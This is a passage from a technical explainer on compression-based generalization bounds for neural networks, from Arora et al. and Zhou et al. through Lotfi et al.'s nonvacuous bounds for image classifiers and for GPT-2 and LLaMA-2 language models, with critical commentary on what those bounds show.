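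If the compressed network has q parameters with v possible values each, its error rate is at most the original network's training error plus a term proportional to √(q·ln v / n), where n is the number of training images. This is the textbook bound for v^q equally weighted models. The training error here also counts images that the original network classifies correctly by only a small margin, since the compressed network might misclassify them.

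Arora and colleagues' counts of effective parameters for VGG-19 varied widely by layer. They could reduce the twelfth layer from 2.36 million weights to about 22,700 parameters, or 1 percent, but the sixth layer, with 590,000 weights, needed 3.5 million parameters, nearly six times as many. The seven layers they list total about 4.2 million parameters, against 50,000 training images. These counts also leave out constants, logarithms and the dependence on depth. In the theorem for fully connected networks, the missing factor includes 72 times the square of the depth, which is about 26,000 for 19 layers. The bound was therefore vacuous by a wide margin, although the closest earlier bound in their comparison came to about 10¹⁵ on the same scale.

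Arora and colleagues were mainly looking for a measurable property that correlates with generalization, and the cushion is a plausible candidate. They trained two copies of AlexNet to 100 percent training accuracy, one on the true CIFAR-10 labels and one on shuffled labels. The network trained on true labels had larger cushions and reached 77.22 percent validation accuracy, compared with 9.86 percent for the other.

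Their theorem covers only the compressed network. Extending it to the original would require showing that the two networks behave alike on all inputs, not just the training images, and they left this for future work. Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021) extended the theorem to the original network in *Compression Implies Generalization*.

### The first bound for ImageNet

Arora and colleagues proved that a short description exists. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, instead ran compression methods that engineers had already developed for phones and other small devices, and measured the resulting file. The procedure has three steps:

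- Pruning sets the least important weights to zero while the rest continue to train.
- Quantization rounds each surviving weight to one of a few shared values, listed in a codebook.
- Coding writes out the codebook, the positions of the surviving weights, and the codebook entry that each one uses.

Their first example was LeNet-5, a convolutional network for MNIST with 431,000 weights. They pruned all but 1.5 percent of the weights and stored each of the remaining 6,500 or so in 4 bits. The file was 8.1 KB. The weight values take up about 3.2 KB, and most of the rest records which weights they kept.

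They then shortened the description further using an idea from previous decades, that precise weights waste bits. The posterior adds Gaussian noise to each surviving weight, and the prior is a mixture of Gaussians centered on all the networks the code can express, with more weight on those with shorter codes. The noise saved 1.88 KB, which left an effective size of 6.23 KB and a bound of 46 percent. Like Dziugaite and Roy's bound, this one applies to a randomized classifier, but the classifier distinguishes all ten digits instead of two groups of five.

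For ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes, Zhou and colleagues needed a small network to start with, so they chose a version of MobileNet, which was designed for phones, and pruned two thirds of its parameters. The file was 452 KB, and the noise reduced the effective size to 350 KB. The noisy network classified 65 percent of the training images correctly. The bound on its error rate was 96.5 percent, or 89 percent if a correct answer among its top five guesses counts. Random guessing has error rates of 99.9 and 99.5 percent, respectively. The theorem therefore guarantees that the network classifies at least 3.5 percent of new images correctly, 35 times the rate of guessing but far below the 60 percent that the pruned network achieved on validation images.

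The familiar square-root formula would have been useless here. An effective size of 350 KB is about 1.55 nats per training image, which gives a penalty of 88 points on top of a training error of 35 percent. Zhou and colleagues used another formula of Catoni's,

R(Q) ≤ ( 1 − e^(−(λ·r(Q) + K)/n) ) / ( 1 − e^(−λ/n) )

where K is the KL divergence plus small terms that pay for the confidence level and the choice of λ. With the best λ, the result is almost the same as that of the Langford–Seeger inequality.

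The published value is slightly too low because Zhou and colleagues left the biases and the batch-normalization parameters (which rescale the signals between layers) out of the file size, reasoning that there are few of them. Without retraining or adding noise, they also applied the bound to SqueezeNet, a small network that others had already compressed to 0.47 MB. The resulting bound was 98.6 percent, which is still nonvacuous.

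Better compression would quickly tighten the bound. Zhou and colleagues imagined a network with 90 percent training accuracy and 70 percent test accuracy, compressed to 30 KB. The Langford–Seeger formula would bound its error rate at about 32 percent, two percentage points above its test error of 30 percent.

Zhou and colleagues also examined networks that overfit. If a network makes fewer mistakes on its training images than on new ones, its mistakes reveal something about which images it was trained on. The network must therefore contain information about the training set, and a larger generalization gap requires more of it. They proved a corresponding lower limit on the average number of bits needed to describe a trained network. In effect, this restates the compression bound, under which a short code implies a small gap, so a large gap implies a long code. A network with a small gap doesn't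 necessarily have a short code.

To test this, they trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with different shares of the labels randomized, until it fit all the labels, and then pruned it. Removing half the weights barely reduced training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. As more weights were removed, accuracy fell faster in the networks trained on more random labels. Being able to discard half of a network's weights is therefore little evidence that it has learned anything.

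### Training in a random subspace

Pruning spends much of its code on positions. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, had meanwhile found a way to describe a network that needs no positions at all, although they weren't trying to prove bounds. They wrote the D weights of a network as

θ = θ₀ + P·w

where θ₀ is the random initialization, P is a random matrix with D rows and d columns, and w is a list of d numbers. Training adjusts only w. The network keeps its full size, but its weights can move in only d directions, chosen at random. Anyone who has the random seeds for θ₀ and P can rebuild the whole network from w.

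Li and colleagues raised d until the network reached 90 percent of the accuracy of ordinary training, and called that value the intrinsic dimension of the problem. For a fully connected network with 199,210 weights on MNIST, it was about 750. At 32 bits each, 750 numbers take up about 3 KB. Across 20 fully connected networks whose number of weights varied by a factor of 24, the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. On CIFAR-10, the intrinsic dimension was 2,900 for a small convolutional network and 9,000 for a fully connected one.

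These figures depend on the target accuracy and the optimizer. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) makes the same point about its own estimates. It also reports that in small synthetic tests, pruned and retrained networks often reached a low loss with fewer parameters than networks trained in a random subspace. But a bound depends on the number of bits needed to encode the network, and for a pruned network these must include the positions of its parameters as well as their values.

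### 3,500 coordinates and seven levels

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) turned subspace training into a compression method in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. Their best CIFAR-10 bound comes from a small convolutional network with about 63,000 weights, trained in a subspace of 3,500 dimensions.

A full random matrix P for this network would have 220 million entries. Lotfi and colleagues instead computed each entry as a product of entries from two much smaller random matrices, which together have about 30,000 entries, and found that training worked just as well. When training from scratch, they added a second random matrix that acts only on the batch-normalization parameters and the final layer, because these few parameters have a large effect on the output.

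The next step is to quantize w by replacing each of its 3,500 coordinates with the nearest of seven levels. Training then continues for another 30 passes through the data, adjusting the coordinates and the levels together. Rounding normally blocks gradient descent, since a tiny change in a coordinate usually leaves its rounded value the same. The standard remedy is to treat rounding as the identity function when computing the gradient. The levels need not be evenly spaced, so training can move them to reduce the harm from rounding.

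Finally, Lotfi and colleagues wrote out the sequence of levels with arithmetic coding. This method represents the whole sequence as one interval between 0 and 1. It starts with the full interval and, for each coordinate, keeps a fraction of it equal to the frequency of that coordinate's level. Common levels shrink the interval less, and a wider interval takes fewer bits to identify. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the frequencies of the levels, the code needs about H bits per coordinate, where H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ is their entropy. With d coordinates and m levels, the total is at most

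⌈d·H⌉ + 2 + m·(16 + ⌈log₂ d⌉) bits

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The last term pays for the levels, at 16 bits each, and for their frequencies.

For CIFAR-10, seven equally common levels would have an entropy of 2.81 bits per coordinate, so the coordinates need at most 9,826 bits. The rest adds 198 bits, for a total of at most 10,024 bits, or 1.2 KB. Storing every coordinate in 3 bits would have taken 10,500 bits, so arithmetic coding helped only a little. Most of the saving came from using few coordinates and few levels.

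The best dimension depends on the data. A larger subspace lets the network fit better but takes more bits to encode. Lotfi and colleagues therefore tried a range of dimensions and kept the one with the lowest bound. The bound still holds when the choice is made after seeing the results, as long as the code records that choice. They chose among 18 dimensions, 5 settings for the number of levels, 4 learning rates and 2 ways of initializing the levels, for a total of 720 combinations, so recording the choice takes less than 10 bits.

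### Bounds from MNIST to ImageNet

Like Zhou and colleagues, Lotfi and colleagues used Catoni's formula. Their bounds hold with 95 percent confidence. The table gives the bounds for networks trained from scratch, and the last column gives those for networks that started from weights trained on another data set. The training errors are approximate values calculated from each bound and code length with the Langford–Seeger formula.

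| Data | Random guessing | Bound | Code | Training error (inferred) | Bound after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 0.4 KB | 4% | 9.0% (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 90% | 32.8% | 0.8 KB | 16% | 28.2% (CIFAR-10) |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 90% | 36.1% | 1.3 KB | 16% | 29.1% (ImageNet) |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 1.2 KB | 32% | 35.1% (ImageNet) |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 4.1 KB | 63% | 81.3% (ImageNet) |
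| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | 46.3 KB | 73% | – |

All of these bounds are nonvacuous, and most are far lower than earlier ones whose priors also didn't depend on the training data. The best such bound for MNIST had been 21.7 percent, and Lotfi and colleagues got 89.9 percent when they ran the same method on CIFAR-10. To see how much the subspace contributed, they replaced it with pruning and kept the other steps the same. The compressed MNIST classifier grew from 0.4 to 6.5 KB, and its bound rose to 47.9 percent. On CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped sharply once they had pruned about half the weights, so the compressed classifier still took up 57.8 KB and the bound was 100 percent.

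The CIFAR-10 bound uses a code of 1.2 KB, which is about 9,830 bits, or 6,810 nats. With 50,000 training images, the square-root penalty is √(6,810 / 100,000), or 26 percentage points. The remaining 32 points, more than half of the bound, are the compressed network's training error, whereas ordinary networks can fit the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly. An audit by Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, also found that the compressed network's training error is large, and that it grows with the sample size while the code length hardly changes.

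On CIFAR-10, Catoni's formula gives nearly the same bound as the square-root formula because the error rates are close to one half. On MNIST, it gives a much tighter bound of 11.6 percent, whereas the square-root penalty alone is 13.4 points.

ImageNet shows how far the search will go in giving up accuracy for a shorter code. Compared with Zhou and colleagues' network, the code is less than a seventh as long, but the inferred training error is about twice as high. The bound improves by only three points. (The paper gives 93.5 percent in its tables and 94.1 percent in its text.)

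Pretraining helps most on CIFAR-10, where it lowers the bound by 23 points. Lotfi and colleagues started from EfficientNet-B0, a much larger network already trained on ImageNet, and encoded only the change from those weights. The code was about as long as before, at 1.0 KB, but the inferred training error fell from 32 to 14 percent. The bound is valid because the starting weights don't depend on the CIFAR-10 sample, but it accounts only for what the network learned after pretraining. Starting from weights trained on part of CIFAR-10 itself lowers the bound to 16.6 percent, though that result depends almost entirely on the images held back from that training.

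### Disturbing the labels and the pixels

Lotfi and colleagues then changed the data or the network, one thing at a time, to see whether the bounds would change in the same way as generalization. One set of experiments compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one, each with about 500,000 weights. On CIFAR-10 the convolutional network got the better bound, consistent with its better performance in practice.

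With shuffled labels, both networks had bounds of 100 percent at every subspace dimension. In a small subspace they couldn't fit the labels, and in a large one the code was longer than the labels. This result is mainly a check on the method, because any valid bound had to be vacuous here. It also confirms that the short codes for the true labels reflect a regularity in the data, since the same networks and compressor produced no short codes that fit the shuffled labels. Li and colleagues had measured something similar on MNIST, where shuffling the labels of 50,000 images raised the intrinsic dimension from 750 to 190,000, or 3.8 dimensions per label.

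Shuffling the pixels is more informative. Lotfi and colleagues applied one fixed rearrangement to every image, which moved neighboring pixels far apart without losing any information. The bound for a fully connected network stayed about the same, because such a network treats all pixel positions alike. The convolutional network, which relies on patterns among neighboring pixels, became much less compressible and lost its advantage. On MNIST, Li and colleagues found that the same treatment raised the intrinsic dimension of a convolutional network from 290 to 1,400 and left that of a fully connected network at 750. The code length therefore measures how well the architecture suits the data.

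An experiment with rotations supports the same conclusion. Lotfi and colleagues compared two networks with about 1.45 million weights each, one of which was equivariant to rotations, meaning that turning the image by a multiple of 45 degrees changes the network's internal signals in a predictable way. On 12,000 rotated MNIST digits, the equivariant network was more compressible and had the better bound. This advantage disappeared on upright digits. Since the two networks were almost the same size, the number of weights can't explain the difference.

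### Larger networks and noisier training

The bounds do not reproduce the usual finding that larger neural networks generalize better. Lotfi and colleagues varied the width of their CIFAR-10 network, from about 4,000 weights to about 9 million. The bound was best at 63,000 weights, slightly more than one per training image. Larger networks compressed by a greater factor, but their compressed size still grew slowly, and the bound got worse. Lotfi and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that a better, nonlinear compression method might reverse the trend. Until someone finds such a method, the bounds are better at explaining why a particular network generalizes than why adding weights helps.

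Larger networks do better on a related measure, the total message length from Hinton and van Camp's scheme, which here is the code for the network plus the code for the correct labels given its predictions. Written out directly, the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels take 20.3 KB. The best network brought the total down to 8.6 KB, and it was larger than the network with the best bound. The two measures can rank networks differently because the bound counts wrong answers, while the label code also gets shorter when the network becomes more confident in right ones. The 8.6 KB total is measured directly on the training set, so it doesn't depend on any assumption about how the images were sampled. It is strong evidence that the labels follow from the images by a rule with a short description.

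Under some conditions, the bounds also track double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network gets wider. Lotfi and colleagues showed this with 20 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels corrupted and the subspace fixed at 35,000 dimensions, ten times the number that gave their best bound.

In their last comparison, Lotfi and colleagues computed bounds for networks trained with SGD and with full-batch training, which removes the noise in SGD's steps by using all the examples for every step. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, the best bounds were 11.6 percent with noise and 11.2 percent without. For ResNet-18, a larger network, on CIFAR-10, they were 74.7 percent with noise and 75.3 percent without. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that the noise isn't necessary for understanding why networks generalize, though many researchers believe that networks generalize because it guides training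 toward good solutions.

The results support the narrower claim that bounds of about this quality are possible without the noise. The best CIFAR-10 bound worsened from 58.2 to 61.4 percent when the noise was removed, while repeated runs typically differed by only about half a point. All the training also took place in small random subspaces. That restriction already rules out most settings of the weights, so the optimizer's bias toward certain solutions may have mattered less than in ordinary training.

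### From the compressed network back to the original

Like Arora and colleagues' theorem, all these bounds apply only to the compressed network, not to the uncompressed one that people use. The compressed CIFAR-10 classifier gets a third of its training images wrong, so it is too inaccurate to deploy. Lotfi and colleagues left open whether one could relate the compressed and uncompressed networks.

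*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) bounds the error rate of the original network using its compressed version. When the original network is wrong, either the compressed network is wrong too or the two disagree. The original's error rate is therefore at most the compressed network's error rate plus the rate of disagreement, which one can estimate from unlabeled images. Earlier attempts to link a network to its compressed version had produced bounds with constants that nobody could compute.

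For an ordinary ResNet-18 with a test error of 5.84 percent on CIFAR-10, this method gives a bound of 35.06 percent, with 20.15 points from the compressed network and nearly 15 from the disagreement. Most of the learning again came from ordinary training rather than the code. Bazinet and colleagues trained the compressed network on half of the training images in the usual way, then adapted it with a 0.03 KB code, which barely improved it. A better disagreement estimate could not bring the bound close to the true error either. The compressed network has a test error of about 15 percent, so it must disagree with the original on at least 9 percent of images, and its error plus the disagreement can't fall below about 24 percent.

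In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive bounds without using code length. They classify held-out images by their nearest neighbors in the network's last hidden layer, then measure how often the network disagrees with this classifier and how much its predictions change when part of the training set is missing. For ResNet-50, the bounds are 12.4 percent on CIFAR-10 and 44.6 percent on CIFAR-100.

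## GPT-2 and LLaMA-2: the first bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually follow. The compression bounds for image classifiers don't carry over directly, for three reasons. They assume independent examples, but each token in a text depends on the ones before it. They also require a loss with an upper limit, and the standard loss for language models has none. Finally, language models have far more weights. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million, about 2,000 times as many as the CIFAR-10 classifier with the best bound.

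Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues worked around all three obstacles in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, which first appeared in December 2023.

### Whole documents as samples

Their data came from OpenWebText, a public collection of about 8 million web pages with 9 billion tokens. They treated each page as one independent draw, which allows the words within a page to depend on each other in any way. Web pages copy from one another, so even this is only approximately true, but it is far more plausible than independence between words. The loss on a page of L tokens is

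−(1/L) · Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to token xᵢ after the tokens before it. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/16 has a loss of 4 bits per token. Random guessing among the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2's vocabulary has a loss of 15.62 bits.

This approach reduces the sample size in the bound from 9 billion tokens to 8 million pages, because a page averages about 1,100 tokens.

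### Prediction smoothing

If a model gives the correct token a probability of zero, its loss is infinite. One such token in an unseen document could make the population risk infinite too, and no training sample can rule that out. Prediction smoothing removes the problem by mixing the model's prediction with random guessing:

p_h(x) = (1 − α)·p(x) + α/V

Here V is the size of the vocabulary and α is a number between 0 and 1. The smoothed probability is lowest, at α/V, when the model gives the token a probability of zero. It is highest, at 1 − α + α/V, when the model is certain of the token. The loss therefore lies in an interval of width

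Δ = log₂( (1 − α + α/V) / (α/V) ) = log₂( 1 + (1 − α)V/α )

The loss on a page averages the losses on its tokens, so it lies in the same interval. The compression bound then applies, with its square-root penalty multiplied by Δ.

Smoothing adds at most log₂ 1/(1 − α) bits to the loss on any token. With α = 0.1, that is 0.15 bits, and the interval is 18.8 bits wide. Reducing α to 0.01 makes the added loss negligible but widens the interval to 22.2 bits, which makes the penalty 18 percent larger. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues tried a grid of values and kept the best one. (Another option, which Bazinet and colleagues use alongside smoothing, is to clamp the probabilities at a small positive minimum.)

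Evaluating the training loss on 8 million pages takes a lot of compute, so Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues estimated it from a random subsample and added a second Hoeffding term, Δ·√(ln(1/δ₂)/2n), where n is now the size of the subsample and δ₂ is this term's share of the permitted failure probability. With 10,000 samples and δ₂ close to 0.05, the extra term is 1.2 percent of Δ, or 0.23 bits at α = 0.1.

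### SubLoRA

The remaining obstacle is the length of the code. With 8 million samples and an interval of 18.8 bits, a penalty of 1.5 bits per token allows a code of about 147,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. For GPT-2 small, that is one bit for every 840 weights.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues got down to this range by combining subspace training, which had worked for image classifiers, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method for fine-tuning language models cheaply. LoRA writes a weight matrix W as

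W = W₀ + A·B

where W₀ stays fixed, A is tall and narrow, and B is short and wide. A matrix of 768 by 768 has 589,824 entries. If A has four columns and B has four rows, they have only 6,144 entries between them. SubLoRA goes one step further and doesn't train these entries directly either. It lists the entries of all the A and B matrices in one long vector, sets that vector equal to P·w for a fixed random matrix P, and trains only the much shorter vector w. In the formula θ = θ₀ + LoRA(P·w), a random seed is enough to reproduce the starting weights θ₀ and the matrix P. The code therefore consists almost entirely of w, which they quantized and compressed with arithmetic coding, as for the image classifiers. At 3 bits per coordinate, 18 kilobytes would hold a w of about 49,000 coordinates.

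### The bounds for GPT-2

The table gives the results for GPT-2 small, in bits per token.

| Model | Validation loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 15.62 | – |
| GPT-2 small, trained with SubLoRA | 10.53 | 12.12 |
| GPT-2 small, ordinary training | 4.35 | 70.76 |

The bound of 12.12 bits per token is nonvacuous, since it is 3.5 bits below the loss from random guessing. It is fairly close to the validation loss of the SubLoRA model it covers, but that model is very poor. It improves on random guessing by only 5.1 bits, compared with 11.3 for the ordinary model. The ordinary model's bound is vacuous because the penalty for its code exceeds 60 bits per token.

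The SubLoRA model can't write sentences. A follow-up paper, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024), prints a sample that begins "th he the startedt at its" and continues as a jumble of common words and punctuation. The paper also uses a newer method to compute a bound of 11.3 bits on the same data for a simple table of token frequencies, which ignores context. The table's actual loss must be lower than that bound, so the SubLoRA model's loss of 10.53 bits is less than 0.8 bits better than the table's.

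Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues shuffled the words in the training text, trained GPT-2 small on the result, and found that the bounds got worse. Shuffling preserves the frequency of every word, so a method that captured only frequencies would have given the same bound for both texts. Some of the short code must therefore describe regularities in word order, though the comparison with the frequency table suggests that these account for a small part of the improvement over guessing. In the similar experiment with shuffled pixels, convolutional networks became less compressible.

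Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues also conclude that larger models have better bounds. Their evidence is five models ranging from GPT-2 small to nearly a billion weights, with bounds of 12.12, 11.96, 11.95, 12.10 and 12.01 bits in order of size. The smallest model has the worst bound, but the fourth is only 0.02 bits better, and the largest is worse than the second and third. The whole range is 0.17 bits, about a twentieth of the margin over random guessing. The bound therefore hardly depends on model size, which is still better than for image classifiers, where the bounds got worse as the networks grew. But with SubLoRA, the length of the code depends on w, whose length need not grow with the model. Larger models are "more compressible" in this setting partly because the same small code describes a change to more weights.

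### Tokens as samples

Lotfi and colleagues then found a way to count each token as a sample, without assuming that tokens are independent. Let x₁, …, xₘ be the training text, with all the documents joined into one sequence. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h satisfies

(1/m) Σ E[ −log₂ p_h(Xᵢ | x₍<i₎) | x₍<i₎ ] ≤ −(1/m) Σ log₂ p_h(xᵢ | x₍<i₎) + Δ̂·√( (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2m )

where x₍<i₎ is the text before position i. The first term on the right is the ordinary training loss, and the second is the familiar penalty, with the number of tokens m as the sample size. Δ̂ is the root mean square of the interval widths at the different positions, and equals Δ if α is the same everywhere. The left side is the tokenwise risk. To compute it, one would go through the training text, keep the context at each position, redraw the next token Xᵢ from the data source, and average the model's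 loss over all possible redraws and all positions.

The proof replaces Hoeffding's inequality with one for dependent data. For a fixed model h, let Zᵢ be the expected loss at position i, given the context, minus the actual loss there. The Zᵢ aren't independent, because early words in an article affect later ones. But whatever the text so far, the next Zᵢ has mean zero, because the expected loss is already conditioned on that text.

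Mathematicians call the running sum of such numbers a martingale. An example is the total winnings of a gambler who may choose each game in light of earlier results but can only play fair games. No strategy gives the gambler an advantage, and if the stakes have a limit, the total is unlikely to stray far from zero. Azuma's inequality makes this precise:

Pr[ (1/m) Σ Zᵢ > t ] ≤ e^(−2mt²/Δ̂²)

This has the same form as Hoeffding's inequality, so the rest of the proof is the same as for independent examples.

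With the larger sample of 9 billion tokens, a penalty of 1.5 bits allows a code of about 20 megabytes instead of 18 kilobytes. Twenty megabytes is 1.3 bits for each weight of GPT-2 small.

Lotfi and colleagues also let α vary from token to token. They added a small output layer that chooses α from the context, and trained it to minimize the bound. This layer can smooth less where a confident prediction is safe and more where a mistake is likely. It improved the bounds noticeably. Strictly, Azuma's inequality requires interval widths that are fixed in advance, but here the widths depend on the text. A grid of values, like the one for λ in the proof of the PAC-Bayes theorem, should fix this while loosening the bound only negligibly.

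### What tokenwise risk leaves out

Tokenwise risk covers only contexts from the training text. Population risk would also average over new contexts, like those a model is given in use. The theorem would hold even for a model that predicts well after every passage in its training text and badly after any other. Such a model probably wouldn't have a short code, because it would have to distinguish its training text from other text, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. The document-level bound avoids this problem because it covers whole new documents from the same source.

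Even for familiar contexts, the guarantee is informative only where the next token is uncertain. Redrawing the token after "the capital of France is" will nearly always give "Paris" again, so the tokenwise risk at that position is nearly equal to the training loss. Many tokens could follow a full stop, so a model that had only memorized the one in the training text would do badly on a redraw.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the second situation is common. Nobody can redraw tokens from the true source, because a long passage usually occurs only once and has only one continuation. They therefore used LLaMA-2-7B, a model from Meta with 7 billion weights, as a stand-in for the source, and measured the entropy of its predictions on contexts from the training text. The entropy was high for many tokens. It tended to fall within a passage, but on average it was as high at the 768th token as at the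 128th. This supports their argument, but LLaMA-2's entropy can overstate the uncertainty of the source, because it also reflects what the model hasn't learned. An expert on the subject of a passage might find the next word much easier to predict.

A fixed context suits some applications, such as antibody design, where biologists often start from an existing sequence of amino acids and change it at particular positions. Lotfi and colleagues trained three models on human antibody sequences, with 94, 212 and 377 million weights, and obtained bounds of 1.62, 2.06 and 2.41 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for random guessing. The three models had almost the same validation loss, so the bounds differ mainly because of the length of the code.

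### From GPT-2 to LLaMA-2

SubLoRA proved too restrictive once the code could be longer. The table shows token-level bounds for different ways of compressing GPT-2 small, again on OpenWebText.

| Method | Bound (bits per token) | Bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 10.49 | 90.4% |
| Kronecker products in a random subspace | 10.02 | 88.8% |
| Kronecker products | 8.03 | 80.8% |
| LoRA, all linear layers | 7.85 | 78.2% |
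| Monarch matrices | 7.65 | 75.9% |
| Ordinary training, then quantization | 7.61 | 74.8% |
| Random guessing | 15.62 | 99.99% |

The error rate counts a prediction as wrong if the model's most probable token isn't the actual one. Kronecker products and Monarch matrices both build a large weight matrix from smaller ones. A Kronecker product places a scaled copy of one small matrix at each entry of another. A Monarch matrix is the product of two matrices that are zero outside blocks along the diagonal, with a fixed reordering in between. Restricting training to a random subspace now does more harm than good, because the code was already short enough without it.

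The best bound is for a GPT-2 small model that OpenAI trained in the ordinary way and whose weights Lotfi and colleagues only quantized afterwards. This is the first bound in the series for a language model that writes grammatical English, although the quantized model still differs from the original.

The same treatment gave worse bounds for the larger versions of GPT-2, at 8.50 bits for 355 million weights and 10.47 for 774 million. This weakens another of the paper's claims, that the bounds predict how well a model performs on other tasks. Lotfi and colleagues report that the bounds for GPT-2 small, medium and large correlate at 98.9 percent with perplexity (a measure of prediction error) and at 99.4 percent with error rates on standard language tests. They used models trained with SubLoRA, whose bounds improve slightly with size. Three models is a small sample, and for the quantized versions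 of the same sizes the correlation would be negative, because the bounds get worse as the test results improve.

For LLaMA-2, Lotfi and colleagues used public versions that others had quantized with QuIP#. This method rounds each layer's weights in a way that changes the layer's outputs as little as possible on typical inputs, and it can store a weight in 2 bits. Lotfi and colleagues compressed the quantized files with gzip and used the compressed size as the code length. The evaluation text was Amber, a public data set of 1.2 trillion tokens.

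The main results are bounds of 4.28, 4.51 and 6.39 bits per token for 2-bit models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, respectively. Random guessing among LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens would give 14.97. The 6.39 is probably a mistake. The full results in the appendix give 6.14 for the 70B model and 6.40 for its chat version, and the error rates listed with the 6.39 match the chat version's. The table below uses the appendix figures.

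| Model | 2 bits per weight | 3 bits | 4 bits | Bound on error rate, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 4.28 | 4.35 | 4.49 | 47.6% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 4.52 | 4.76 | 4.96 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 6.14 | 6.77 | 7.33 | 56.2% |

All the bounds are far below random guessing. But they get worse with model size, even though the larger models predict the text better, because the penalty grows more than the training loss falls. In a rough calculation, the 70B model at 2 bits per weight has a code of 140 billion bits, so the square root in the penalty is √(140 × 0.693 / 2,400), or 0.20. With an interval of 15 bits, which corresponds to α = 0.5, the penalty is about 3 bits per token. For the 7B model it is just under 1 bit. The training losses of the LLaMA models all lie between about 2.6 and 3.0 bits, so a larger model can lower the loss by a few tenths of a bit, while the penalty rises by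 about 2 bits from the 7B model to the 70B. Using more bits per weight also makes the bounds worse, for the same reason.

At every size, the chat model's bound is about a quarter of a bit higher than the base model's. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for dialogue harms generalization in next-token prediction. But the two models have the same number of weights, so their penalties are practically equal, and the gap is the difference between their losses on Amber, which can be measured without computing a bound.

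### Comparison with Markov chains

A bound of 7.6 bits on OpenWebText might reflect only crude statistics, such as which words are common and which pairs of words occur together. To check, Lotfi and colleagues computed token-level bounds for Markov chains. A chain of order k predicts the next token from a table of how often each possible token followed the last k tokens. For comparison, they also trained and compressed versions of GPT-2 small that could use only the last k tokens.

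| Tokens of context | Bound for Markov chain | Bound for GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 15.3 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 7.9 |
| 1,024 | – | 7.6 |

With no context or one token of context, the Markov chain has a better bound than the network. With longer contexts its bound is much worse, because it has to store a separate count for every combination of tokens, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with context length. A network can treat similar contexts alike, so it doesn't need an entry for each.

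The higher-order chains are weak baselines, though, because they were learned from only a million tokens. When a chain of order 4 is given a combination it did not see in that sample, its prediction depends only on the smoothing term. With α = 0.1, this gives a loss of 18.9 bits, which is worse than random guessing. Practical Markov models avoid this by falling back on shorter contexts. The best chain in the table, at 10.5 bits, is a fairer comparison, and the full GPT-2 beats it by 2.9 bits. That margin rules out the idea that the bound reflects only pairs of words. However, SubLoRA's token-level bound of 10.49 is no better than the chain's result.

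Lotfi and colleagues take the comparison as evidence that transformers, the type of network that GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 use, capture long-range correlations. Their table supports this only modestly, because four tokens of context bring GPT-2's bound down to 7.9 bits and the other 1,020 lower it by only another 0.3 bits.

### Patterns and random sequences under quantization

Compression bounds rely on the idea that regularities can be described more briefly than arbitrary facts. Lotfi and colleagues tested a consequence of this idea on integer sequences. They generated 984 sequences from short formulas, and random sequences by drawing integers from the same set. They trained GPT-2 small from scratch on each kind separately, for 1,000 passes through the data. Then they quantized the trained models to fewer and fewer levels and measured how accurately each one still predicted the integers in its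 training sequences.

Accuracy on the random sequences fell much sooner. Zhou and colleagues had seen something similar when pruning image classifiers: accuracy dropped faster if more of the training labels were random. Lotfi and colleagues also cite Jin and colleagues, who found that shrinking a language model damages its recall of facts before its ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

They describe the experiment as a contrast between memorization and reasoning, though "reasoning" is a strong word for continuing a sequence of integers. The experiment measures accuracy on the training sequences, so it doesn't show whether the model had learned the formulas or had stored the patterned sequences in a form that better withstands rounding. It does show that coarse rounding destroys arbitrary information first. If the same holds for ordinary text, a 2-bit model should retain regularities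 better than arbitrary details.

### When the evaluation text may be new to the model

Meta has not disclosed LLaMA-2's training texts, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of Amber was among them. Lotfi and colleagues note that their bounds are valid either way, because the theorem doesn't require h to come from training on the evaluation text. This is correct, but it raises the question of whether a bound with a penalty for code length is needed at all.

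If none of Amber was in the training data, LLaMA-2 was fixed before anyone looked at the sample, and the opinion-poll argument applies. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls the bound from such a test set "essentially, perfectly tight". It requires only that the test examples are independent and that the choice of model doesn't depend on them. The bound has no code-length term, and for an error rate its margin is at most √(ln(1/δ)/2n), whatever the size of the model.

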